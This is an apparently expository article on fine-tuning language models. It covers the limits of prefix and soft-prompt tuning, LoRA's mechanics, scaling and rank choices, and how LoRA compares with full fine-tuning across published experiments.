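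Wang, Chen and colleagues moved the prefix out of the softmax so that it no longer competes for attention. Their method leaves the head's original output unchanged and adds φ(q) M to it, where q is the query, φ is a simple nonlinear function and M is a trained matrix. Over six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was on average 29.4 percentage points higher than with prefix tuning and 8.1 points higher than with LoRA. But the method also replaces the prefix with a more flexible matrix, so the gain doesn't show whether the competition or the prefix's lower flexibility had limited prefix tuning. They acknowledge that the design needs more thorough testing.

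### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Making a soft prompt longer adds parameters but does not guarantee that it can fit a small training set. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved this for a transformer with one layer. Under some assumptions about the model's weights, they constructed two training examples that no soft prompt of any length fits exactly.

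The two inputs have different first tokens but the same last token, x₀, and the task specifies a different output at x₀ for each. Since the last token is the same, its query is the same in both examples, and so is v, the average of the prompt's values under that query. At x₀, the head's output in example i is λᵢ cᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) v, where cᵢ is the output without a prompt and λᵢ is the text's share of the attention. A prompt can make λᵢ very small but never zero.

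A three-dimensional case shows how this can fail. Suppose c₁ = (1, 0, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1, 0), and the correct answers require the head to output (0, 0, 1) in the first example and (0, 0, 2) in the second. To cancel c₁, v must have a negative first number and a zero second number, but to cancel c₂ it must have a zero first number and a negative second number, so no v works for both. Adding more prompt vectors doesn't help, because x₀ still receives only their average, v.

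Wang, Chauhan and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets built according to the proof. Beyond a certain prompt length, extra vectors no longer reduced the error. Training either the MLP's weights or a small LoRA adapter on the MLP brought the error almost to zero. An MLP can fit the examples because it receives different activations for the two inputs and can map each to its own output.

The theorem covers only exact fitting of examples with a single layer, and the paper leaves its extension to several layers for future work. A separate result covers deeper models, but it requires limiting how strongly each layer transforms its input, so that the whole network never maps two different inputs to the same output. Under that condition, no prompt can fit a dataset in which two inputs share an answer. The paper also proves that a transformer can be constructed for which a suitable prompt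 approximates any reasonably smooth function to a chosen accuracy. As with the lookup table of Petrov and colleagues, what the prompt can do depends on the frozen weights.

The comparison of parameter counts is less decisive. To fit some datasets of n examples, where n is smaller than the vector length d, a prompt needs at least n vectors, or nd parameters. LoRA can fit the same datasets with a parameter count that is also proportional to nd. Prompts might need many more than nd parameters, but the bound doesn't prove that they do.

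### Prompts as evidence about a coin

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory to study the limits of prompts. When a model is trained on sequences from many sources without being told which source produced each one, the best it can do is weigh the possible sources by how well they fit the sequence so far, and average their predictions using those weights. This is Bayesian inference, and on this account a prompt is evidence that changes how much weight each source gets.

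The experiments used coin flips, for which the best predictions are known exactly. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from one coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the best prediction for the next flip is heads with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads.

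Ordinary flips make a poor prompt for this purpose. One head and seven tails bring the prediction to 2/10 = 0.2, but another head moves it to 3/11 = 0.27, although the coin hasn't changed. A prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips would hold the prediction steady, because another head moves it only from 0.200 to 0.201. Six flips can't bring the prediction to 0.2 at all, because one head gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125. The researchers tried all sequences of six flips and found none that was optimal. A soft prompt of six vectors was optimal in both a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time).

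The second target was a mixture in which half of the sequences came from a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads and half from a coin with a 0.8 probability. The best predictor starts at 0.5, moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips reveal which coin is in use, and then stays near that value. After ten heads in a row it predicts 0.80, while the unprompted model predicts 11/12 = 0.92. A balanced prompt of three heads and three tails prevents such extreme predictions but makes the model slow to adapt. After four heads in the sequence itself, the prompted model predicts 8/12 = 0.67, while the best predictor is at 0.80.

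No other sequence of flips would work either. After k heads in n flips, the model's belief about the probability of heads, θ, is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This has a single peak at k/n, but belief divided between 0.2 and 0.8 would need two. The restriction depends on the original training. A model that had met only coins with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 would still give both equal weight after a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails.

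This proof covers prompts made of real flips, so a soft prompt could in principle still have made the predictions optimal for the mixture. Soft prompts of 6 and 25 vectors both improved the predictions but did not make them optimal. Full fine-tuning succeeded, and so did LoRA on the transformer. On this account, prompts fail for mixtures of known tasks as well as for substantially new tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues as evidence that prompts fail for new tasks.

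### Prompts for untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for networks that still had their random starting weights. With a soft prompt, the untrained transformer came close to the best possible predictions for both the two-coin mixture and coins of every probability. Its accuracy dropped quickly after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompt. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM.

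A random network hasn't learned anything about coins for a prompt to update, so these soft prompts probably work by exploiting how signals happen to flow through the random layers. Genewein and colleagues accept that soft prompts fall outside the strict theory, since their vectors match no token and produce internal states that real flips never would. The Bayesian account therefore explains what written prompts can do and correctly predicts that soft prompts fail on the mixture in a trained model, but it doesn't explain how soft prompts work.

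If a prompt can get good predictions out of random weights, its success on a trained model doesn't prove that the model learned the skill in training, though the work of Petrov and colleagues might suggest that it does. How far this applies to language is uncertain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2 encodes. The prefixes did as well as ordinary probes or better with GPT-2's trained weights, but barely better than always giving the most common answer with random weights. Counting heads in a short sequence may be much easier for a random network than analysing a sentence.

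### Measuring how accessible a capability is

Ross Nordby's *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, which uses the size of a soft prompt as a measurement, defines the *conditional distance* between a model M and a behaviour as

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

where D is a dataset that shows the behaviour, L is the loss with a trained prompt of n vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. Where no threshold suggests itself, one can look for the point at which another vector brings no meaningful improvement. The intended use is in safety testing, where a failure to get a dangerous behaviour with written prompts may only mean that nobody found the right words. Nordby chose soft prompts over LoRA and prefix tuning because those methods change the model's inner workings and might add a capability that wasn't there.

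The experiments used language models with 70 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Trained prompts easily made the smallest model repeat a single token, reducing its loss from 19.1 without a prompt to 1.81 with one vector and 0.0004 with four. Chess was much harder. The loss of a model with 160 million parameters fell from 2.40 to 0.94 with 256 vectors and 0.91 with 1,024, but even the best prompts did not reliably produce legal moves. In a third test, 64 vectors mostly returned a chat model to the plain text prediction it did before chat training. Its loss was 2.294, compared with 2.285 for the original model with its own prompt.

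Nordby lists several limits. Training is sensitive to its settings, and the best settings vary with the task and the prompt's length. A large prompt works only if the model can use all of the prompt's vectors accurately. Long prompts take longer to train, so stopping early can give misleading results, and differences between datasets can look like differences in capability. Limited computing power was the greatest obstacle, and most runs ended before the loss had stopped falling. On a path-finding task, for example, the largest model had a lower loss with 16 vectors than with 64, probably because training was unfinished.

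The work on prompts' limits gives two more reasons to interpret these distances carefully. A short distance could partly reflect what prompt training can extract from almost any network. Repeating the measurement on a copy of the model with random weights would test this. A long distance doesn't mean that a behaviour is hard to obtain by other means, since LoRA taught a model to count digits where a prefix of the same size had failed. An evaluator worried about people with access to the weights would therefore have to test fine-tuning as well.

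## How LoRA changes weight matrices

Unlike a prefix, LoRA can change how an attention head matches queries with keys, because it adds a trained matrix to a frozen one. If W₀ is the frozen matrix and x is the vector it multiplies, the layer's output becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter. The rank r and the scaling constant α are set before training.

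### Rank and a small example

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The outputs of a 2×2 matrix of rank 2 can point anywhere in the plane. If one column is a multiple of the other, all the outputs lie on a single line and the matrix has rank 1. The product BA has rank at most r, because A reduces x to r numbers, and B multiplies each of its r columns by one of those numbers and adds the results.

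The smallest useful case has r = 1 and a scaling of 1. Let W₀ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let B = (0, 1)ᵀ (a column) and A = (1, 0) (a row). For x = (3, 5):

- W₀x = (3, 5)
- Ax = 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3
- BAx = 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3)
- h = (3, 5) + (0, 3) = (3, 8)

The added vector always lies along B, but its size and sign depend on the input. For x = (−2, 5) the adapter adds (0, −2), and for x = (0, 5) it adds nothing. A steering vector, in contrast, is the same for every input. With a higher rank r, the adapter adds a mixture of B's r columns, and A determines how much of each column it adds for a given input.

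### Why B starts at zero

Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

Setting both matrices to zero would also do this, but the adapter could never learn. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and the scaling is 1, the gradients for the two matrices are

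for B: g(Ax)ᵀ

for A: (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so if both matrices are zero, both gradients are zero. With A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0)ᵀ, x = (3, 5) and g = (0, −1), the gradient for B is (0, −3) and the gradient for A is zero. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes B to (0, 0.3) and leaves A unchanged. If g stays the same, A's gradient at the next step is −0.3 × (3, 5) = (−0.9, −1.5), so A starts to change too.

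Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, show that for large ranks and a fixed number of steps, changes to A contribute almost nothing. A then works as a nearly fixed random projection, and most of the learning happens in B. If B starts random and A starts at zero instead, most of the learning happens in A, and the best learning rate changes, as described below.

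### What α/r does

The product BA is a sum of r terms, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that the expected change in each term at the first training step is the same whatever the rank. Without scaling, an adapter of rank 64 would change the layer eight times as much as one of rank 8. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average. In the report's experiments, adapters of different ranks had such similar learning curves at the start that the researchers suspected a bug.

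With α = 32, the value used in those experiments, the scaling factor is 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. They reasoned that with Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, though later work disputes this.

### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

Since W₀x + (α/r)BAx equals (W₀ + (α/r)BA)x, an operator can compute the matrix sum once and store it in place of W₀. In the small example, the merged matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (3, 5) gives (3, 8) as before. Subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W₀, and adding the scaled product of another task's matrices, B′ and A′, then switches the model to that task.

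A merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, an advantage over earlier methods that added adapter layers. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 Medium on single inputs of 128 tokens and found that two kinds of adapter layer slowed it by 21 and 30 per cent. On batches of 32 longer inputs, the slowdown was only 2 to 3 per cent.

A merged model can use only one adapter at a time. If the adapters stay separate, a server can process requests for many variants in one batch. It computes W₀x for every request with the shared matrix, then adds BAx from the adapter each request needs. This takes slightly more computation at every adapted matrix than a merged model does. Thinking Machines Lab credits the method to a system called Punica, and widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now support it.

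### Parameters, memory and computation

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or one for every 256 entries. The saving is similar for non-square matrices. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an 11,008 × 4,096 matrix in an MLP of Llama 2, which has 45,088,768 entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has 60,416 parameters.

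GPT-3's query and value matrices are 12,288 by 12,288. At rank 4, each adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 parameters. Adapting both matrices in all 96 layers takes 192 adapters, or about 18.9 million parameters. At two bytes each, these parameters take up about 38 million bytes. Hu and colleagues report a similar size for the saved file, roughly 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 can share one copy of the full model, so they need about 354 gigabytes of storage, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies need 35 terabytes.

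Memory during training falls by less, because the frozen weights still have to be loaded. For GPT-3, it fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Mao and colleagues report that LoRA cut memory for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights from about 60 gigabytes to 23. It saved about 25 gigabytes on Adam's running averages and 14 on gradients, while the adapters added about 2.

LoRA also saves some computation. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications for the output, N² for the gradient passed back to earlier layers, and N² for the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the last N² with about 6Nr multiplications for the adapter. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, the total is 67 per cent of that for full fine-tuning. The adapter adds operations of its own, but by this count skipping the matrix's gradient saves far more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues,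 2026) nevertheless describes LoRA as adding computation in training, most noticeably on a single graphics card. In the original GPT-3 experiments, each card processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

### The original experiments

Hu and colleagues started from earlier evidence that fine-tuning can succeed even when restricted to a small random subspace of a model's weights. They hypothesised that the change in each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank", so that a product BA with a small r can represent it well enough.

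The first tests used GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. RoBERTa base, a model with 125 million weights, averaged 87.2 over eight tasks with 0.3 million LoRA parameters and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. The whole lead came from one small dataset, RTE, where LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning scored 78.7. LoRA led by 0.1 and 0.2 points on two larger models. The full fine-tuning scores came from earlier publications.

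The researchers then adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and summarising chats (SAMSum). The scores for the first two tasks are percentage accuracies, and the third is ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
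|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Trained input vectors | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Trained activations at every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

LoRA at least matched full fine-tuning on all three tasks, allowing for the half-point variation in WikiSQL scores between runs. The full fine-tuning baseline on MultiNLI may have been weak, though, since training only GPT-3's bias vectors (the constants that layers add to their outputs) also beat it, reaching 91.0 per cent. Later studies have tested more carefully when LoRA equals full fine-tuning.

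With 100 training examples from MultiNLI, LoRA reached 63.8 per cent accuracy, while prompts made of trained input vectors reached 37.6 per cent, not far above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Combining the two methods gave 76.2 per cent on WikiSQL, higher than any single method, but brought no gain on MultiNLI.

### What BA changes in W₀

Hu and colleagues also examined whether an adapter strengthens something the frozen matrix already does. They took a trained rank-4 change to the query matrix in GPT-3's 48th layer and found the four input and four output directions in which it acts. They then measured how strongly the original matrix maps those input directions to those output directions, using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

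The original query matrix acted very weakly in the adapter's directions, though more than chance would predict. The whole matrix had a norm of 61.95, but its projection onto the adapter's directions had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The adapter's norm was 6.91, about 21.5 times that of the original matrix in the same directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in its original training but did not emphasise.

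In the 2×2 example, the adapter adds the first number of the input to the second number of the output. The identity matrix has no connection between those two numbers, so the adapter creates a new connection rather than amplifying an existing one.

The factor of 21.5 is weaker evidence than it appears. An adapter of the same size acting in random directions would have a factor of about 345, because the original matrix does so little there. The better evidence is that 0.32 is 16 times the value for random directions. At rank 64, the amplification factor was only about 2, which the researchers take to mean that most of the 64 directions were unnecessary. These measurements come from one query matrix and don't show which features the directions represent.

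### Which matrices to adapt

LoRA can be applied to any weight matrix, but Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLPs for future work. With the number of trainable parameters on GPT-3 fixed at 18 million, spreading the adapters over more matrices worked better than using a higher rank on one. Adapting only the query matrices at rank 8 gave 70.4 per cent on WikiSQL. Adapting the query and value matrices at rank 4 gave 73.7, and so did adapting all four attention matrices at rank 2.

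Many later users also adapted only attention. Current advice is to adapt every weight matrix, especially those in the MLPs. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines Lab found that MLP adapters of rank 128 beat attention adapters of rank 256, although both sets had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters brought no further gain. This may be because the MLPs have the most weights, and the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how the model's predictions change early in fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide that reproduces some of the lab's experiments in common open-source software, also recommends adapting all the matrices.

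Adapting all layers usually helps. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared adapters in every layer with higher-rank adapters in a few chosen layers, keeping the total number of parameters equal. In most cases the adapters in every layer reached a lower loss.

The advice may not hold for hybrid models, which replace much of the attention with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) found that in such models, adapting only attention gave competitive or better accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the parameters. *Auto-Features* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers to find car features in text. The model scored 64.54 per cent with everything adapted, and 64.49 per cent with no adapters on the recurrent projections, which reduced the trainable parameters by 30 per cent. Both versions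 adapted the MLPs, so the test measured only the effect of adapting the recurrent projections.

### Learning rate and scaling

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters more than any other setting. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a Gemma model with 1 billion weights on mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 9.1 per cent at a learning rate of 0.00002, 20.5 per cent at 0.00063 and 1.5 per cent at 0.0036.

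The usual advice for LoRA is to use ten times the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fitted a multiplier of 9.8 to tests on 14 Llama and Qwen models. For runs of under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence favours a multiplier of 15. B starts at zero, and changes to A have little effect until B has grown, so a short run spends a larger share of its time learning slowly. The ratio isn't universal, since Hu and colleagues used a rate 40 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on GPT-3. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

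Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory for the factor of ten. Two papers from 2026 suggest that it depends on how the adapter is set up. Chen and colleagues found that when B started random, A started at zero and the scaling was a constant 1, the best learning rate for LoRA was the same as for full fine-tuning. When A starts random and B starts at zero, with the same scaling, theory predicts that the best rate falls with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Dividing the update by the rank removes this dependence.

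The other paper, *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), blames small values of α. It confirms the factor of ten at α = 16, but finds that as α increases, the best learning rate falls and so does the lowest loss one can reach. If a training step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the product BA changes by

BΔA + ΔB A + ΔB ΔA

The first two terms move the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, but the last may not. Doubling the learning rate doubles ΔA and ΔB and so quadruples the last term, while doubling α only doubles each term. The paper therefore recommends a learning rate typical of full fine-tuning, with α = 256√r. At rank 16 this makes α 1,024, whereas the usual choice is 16 or 32.

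Tuning either α or the learning rate recovers most of the performance lost at the default settings, and tuning α seems to have a modest advantage. A Llama 2 model with rank-128 adapters averaged 33.5 over five mathematics, coding and common-sense scores with ordinary scaling and a full fine-tuning learning rate. The recommended α raised this average to 39.4. Tuning the learning rate alone gave 42.7, and tuning α instead gave 44.9.

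### Choosing the rank

Hu and colleagues found that rank hardly mattered on GPT-3. With adapters on the query and value matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4 per cent at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64. The rank-8 and rank-64 adapters shared mainly their strongest direction, which helps explain why a rank-1 adapter, which has only one direction, did so well. GPT-2 Medium did best at a slightly higher rank. When it wrote restaurant descriptions, its BLEU score was 68.7 at rank 1 and peaked at 70.4 at rank 4. Hu and colleagues didn't expect small ranks to be enough for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a language absent from its original training.

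Current advice is to choose the rank based on the amount of information in the training data. The *LoRA Primer* gives a default rank of 32. For training on example answers, it also gives a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the answers have tokens. Rank-32 adapters on all matrices of the Llama model with 8 billion weights have about 90 million parameters, so by this rule they are large enough for about 90 million answer tokens. Hugging Face suggests rank 256 for training on example answers. For reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, it suggests ranks from 1 to 32 because each reward carries very little information.

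### QLoRA and DoRA

*QLoRA* (2023) stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, so 7 billion weights need about 3.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 14. Its number format has 16 possible values, spaced so that each represents an equal share of normally distributed weights. Gradients pass back through the compressed weights to the LoRA matrices, which remain in a 16-bit format, as *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) explains.

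DoRA (Liu et al., 2024) trains the length and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately. According to *MAP* (2025), it adds the low-rank change to the frozen matrix, rescales each column of the sum to length 1, and then multiplies each column by a trained number. The result can still be merged into a single matrix, according to *ChainDoRA* (2026).

The original DoRA paper reported large improvements over LoRA, but much of the difference may come from the choice of learning rate. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it separately for plain LoRA and each of nine variants, the best scores were generally within 1 to 2 percentage points of one another. On the Gemma model, DoRA's largest gains over LoRA were 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code, both at rank 8. In over 3,000 experiments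 with 20 variants, He and colleagues also found that plain LoRA matched or beat most of them once its settings were right.

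## How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

In experiments, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, or nearly as well, under many conditions. But the two methods can produce quite different weights, and this mainly affects what the model forgets.

### Scores on code and mathematics

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but mostly on tasks that are easy for current models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on harder tasks, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. In one set of runs, the model continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In the other, it trained on written questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and put LoRA adapters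 on all the matrices.

The table gives each run's best accuracy as a percentage. The code scores come from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the mathematics scores from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Coding questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
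| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |

When training on billions of tokens, full fine-tuning was clearly better than LoRA, and its lead grew with more data. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match the score full fine-tuning had at 4 billion. When training on questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning, but more common ranks fell short on code. After four passes through the coding questions, rank 16 scored 35.8 per cent and rank 64 scored 41.7 per cent. When training on a broad mix of instructions and conversations, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

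### Rank, dataset size and batch size

John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab then looked for the conditions under which LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each setup. Their supervised experiments used one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. They compared the models by their loss, which gives cleaner results than test scores.

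High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve, with the loss falling by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. Low-rank adapters followed this curve up to a point that depended on their rank, and then learned more slowly. Further examples still helped them, but less than they would have helped a larger adapter. The lab therefore agrees with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, but adds that most datasets used after a model's original training are small enough for LoRA to keep up.

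Baseten (2025), a company that runs and trains models for customers, saw the same pattern on a clinical note-writing task. At 30,000 examples, each with about 1,000 tokens of output, LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it.

On 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size, the number of examples used for each update, hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. A higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab thinks this is probably because a product BA is harder to train than the whole matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem may matter little in practice.

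In a later and broader comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a small but very consistent gap. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples per run. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement. Such a gap may not be noticeable in the answers, since they found that loss is a reliable guide to quality only among runs with the same model, data and training recipe.

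O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines Lab reports ten times. The learning-rate schedules may explain part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues lowered the rate gradually during each run, whereas the lab kept it constant. In a side test, a constant rate made LoRA perform worse at the high learning rate.

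A poor learning rate can easily create a larger gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning than the ones these studies dispute. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to judge the safety of prompts, with 15 runs per method. At the original learning rates, LoRA was about 2 points behind, and the equivalence test was inconclusive. With tuned rates, LoRA scored 84.45 per cent and full fine-tuning 84.07, which counted as equivalent within a one-point margin.

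### How much an adapter has to store

Thinking Machines Lab explains the effect of rank by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the amount the adapter can store. Earlier work on artificial datasets found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits.

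In supervised training, the total loss during the first pass through the data gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. Language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising 100 million answer tokens takes up to around 100 million bits, far more than a rank-1 adapter can hold. Training needs less capacity than this, because a model can improve on new examples without memorising the old ones.

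The estimate is also a poor way to choose an exact rank. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, a rank-64 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 2 had about 160 million parameters, twice the number of tokens in the coding questions, but still scored well below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges it cannot yet accurately predict when LoRA will perform worse than full fine-tuning.

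Reinforcement learning supplies much less information. In the lab's experiment on a dataset called MATH, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, and each answer earned a reward only for being correct. If every answer provides one bit, the whole run provides

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 adapter has over nine times as many parameters, and at 2 bits per parameter it can store almost 19 times as much information. Consistent with this, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in experiments on both MATH and GSM8K, and worked over a wider range of learning rates. On a larger and harder set of mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model learned almost the same way with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning. With both methods, it began to write longer solutions and to check and revise its own steps.

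The figure of one bit per answer assumes training with a policy gradient method, which makes an answer more or less likely according to a single reward given at the end. Marking an answer correct or incorrect provides a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds one time in ten, the mark provides 0.47 bits, and if it always fails, the mark provides none. The total of 320,000 is therefore a maximum for this method. Other algorithms could extract more from each attempt, such as by also training the model to predict what it will observe.

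### Very small adapters

Some reinforcement learning needs far fewer trainable parameters than even a rank-1 adapter has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a few possible changes to each weight matrix in advance and trained only how much of each to add, with many matrices sharing the same trained numbers. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, brought a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to 91 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 83 per cent for supervised training of the same 13 numbers.

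The size of the improvement is unclear because the main text gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, while the results table gives 88.2 per cent for this model and 76.0 for a smaller one. If the table is correct, the gain is only about 3 points. The effect is clearer on harder tests. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

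The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, so by the one-bit rule the rewards supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers occupy only 208 bits, so training evidently used a tiny part of the information the rewards could have supplied. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems.

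*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters to copy the behaviour of four models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The adapters changed 0.27 to 0.49 per cent of the parameters and matched those models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. This shows that a small adapter can hold the result of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments show that training can also find such an adapter from the rewards alone.

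### The two-thirds ratio

LoRA's lower cost per step can matter even when its final score is the same. As described earlier, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token for an N × N matrix, and LoRA takes 2N² + 6Nr. The 6Nr comes from three operations on each of A and B, which have Nr entries each. The ratio is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

With N = 4,096, LoRA takes close to two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning at low ranks, rising to 79% at rank 256 and 92% at rank 512. Above rank 683, a sixth of N, it would take more computation than full fine-tuning. The count leaves out the attention scores and weighted sums, which require a lot of computation for long texts.

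LoRA uses less computation per step than full fine-tuning, but it saves computation overall only if it doesn't need many more steps. In Biderman and colleagues' runs on mathematics questions, LoRA with rank 256 reached its best score after eight passes through the data, and full fine-tuning after four. Each LoRA pass took 0.79 times as much computation, so LoRA used about 1.6 times as much in total. On coding questions, LoRA reached its best score after four passes and full fine-tuning after eight.

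### Bringing LoRA's updates closer

Several researchers have tried to make each LoRA step resemble the step that full fine-tuning would take. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, start from how an adapter distorts the gradient. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent changes the matrix by −ηG. If LoRA updates only B, with a scaling of 1, the matrix changes by

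−ηGAᵀA

Suppose that A = (2, 0), η = 0.1, and G has zeros in its first row and (−1, −2) in its second. Full fine-tuning adds (0.1, 0.2) to the second row of the matrix, while LoRA adds (0.4, 0). LoRA's first number is four times too large because the squared length of A is 4, and its second is 0 because A's second entry is 0. LoFT divides by the squared length and adds (0.1, 0), which is as close to the full fine-tuning step as this A allows.

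LoFT also updates A and B in turn, which removes the unwanted product of their two changes. Its other main correction is to convert Adam's running averages to fit the current matrices, because these averages contain gradients from earlier steps, when A and B had other values. If the rank is as large as the matrix allows, LoFT becomes identical to full fine-tuning with Adam. LoFT uses up to 26 per cent more memory than LoRA because of the extra data it stores. A simpler version uses less than 6 per cent more and performs almost as well.

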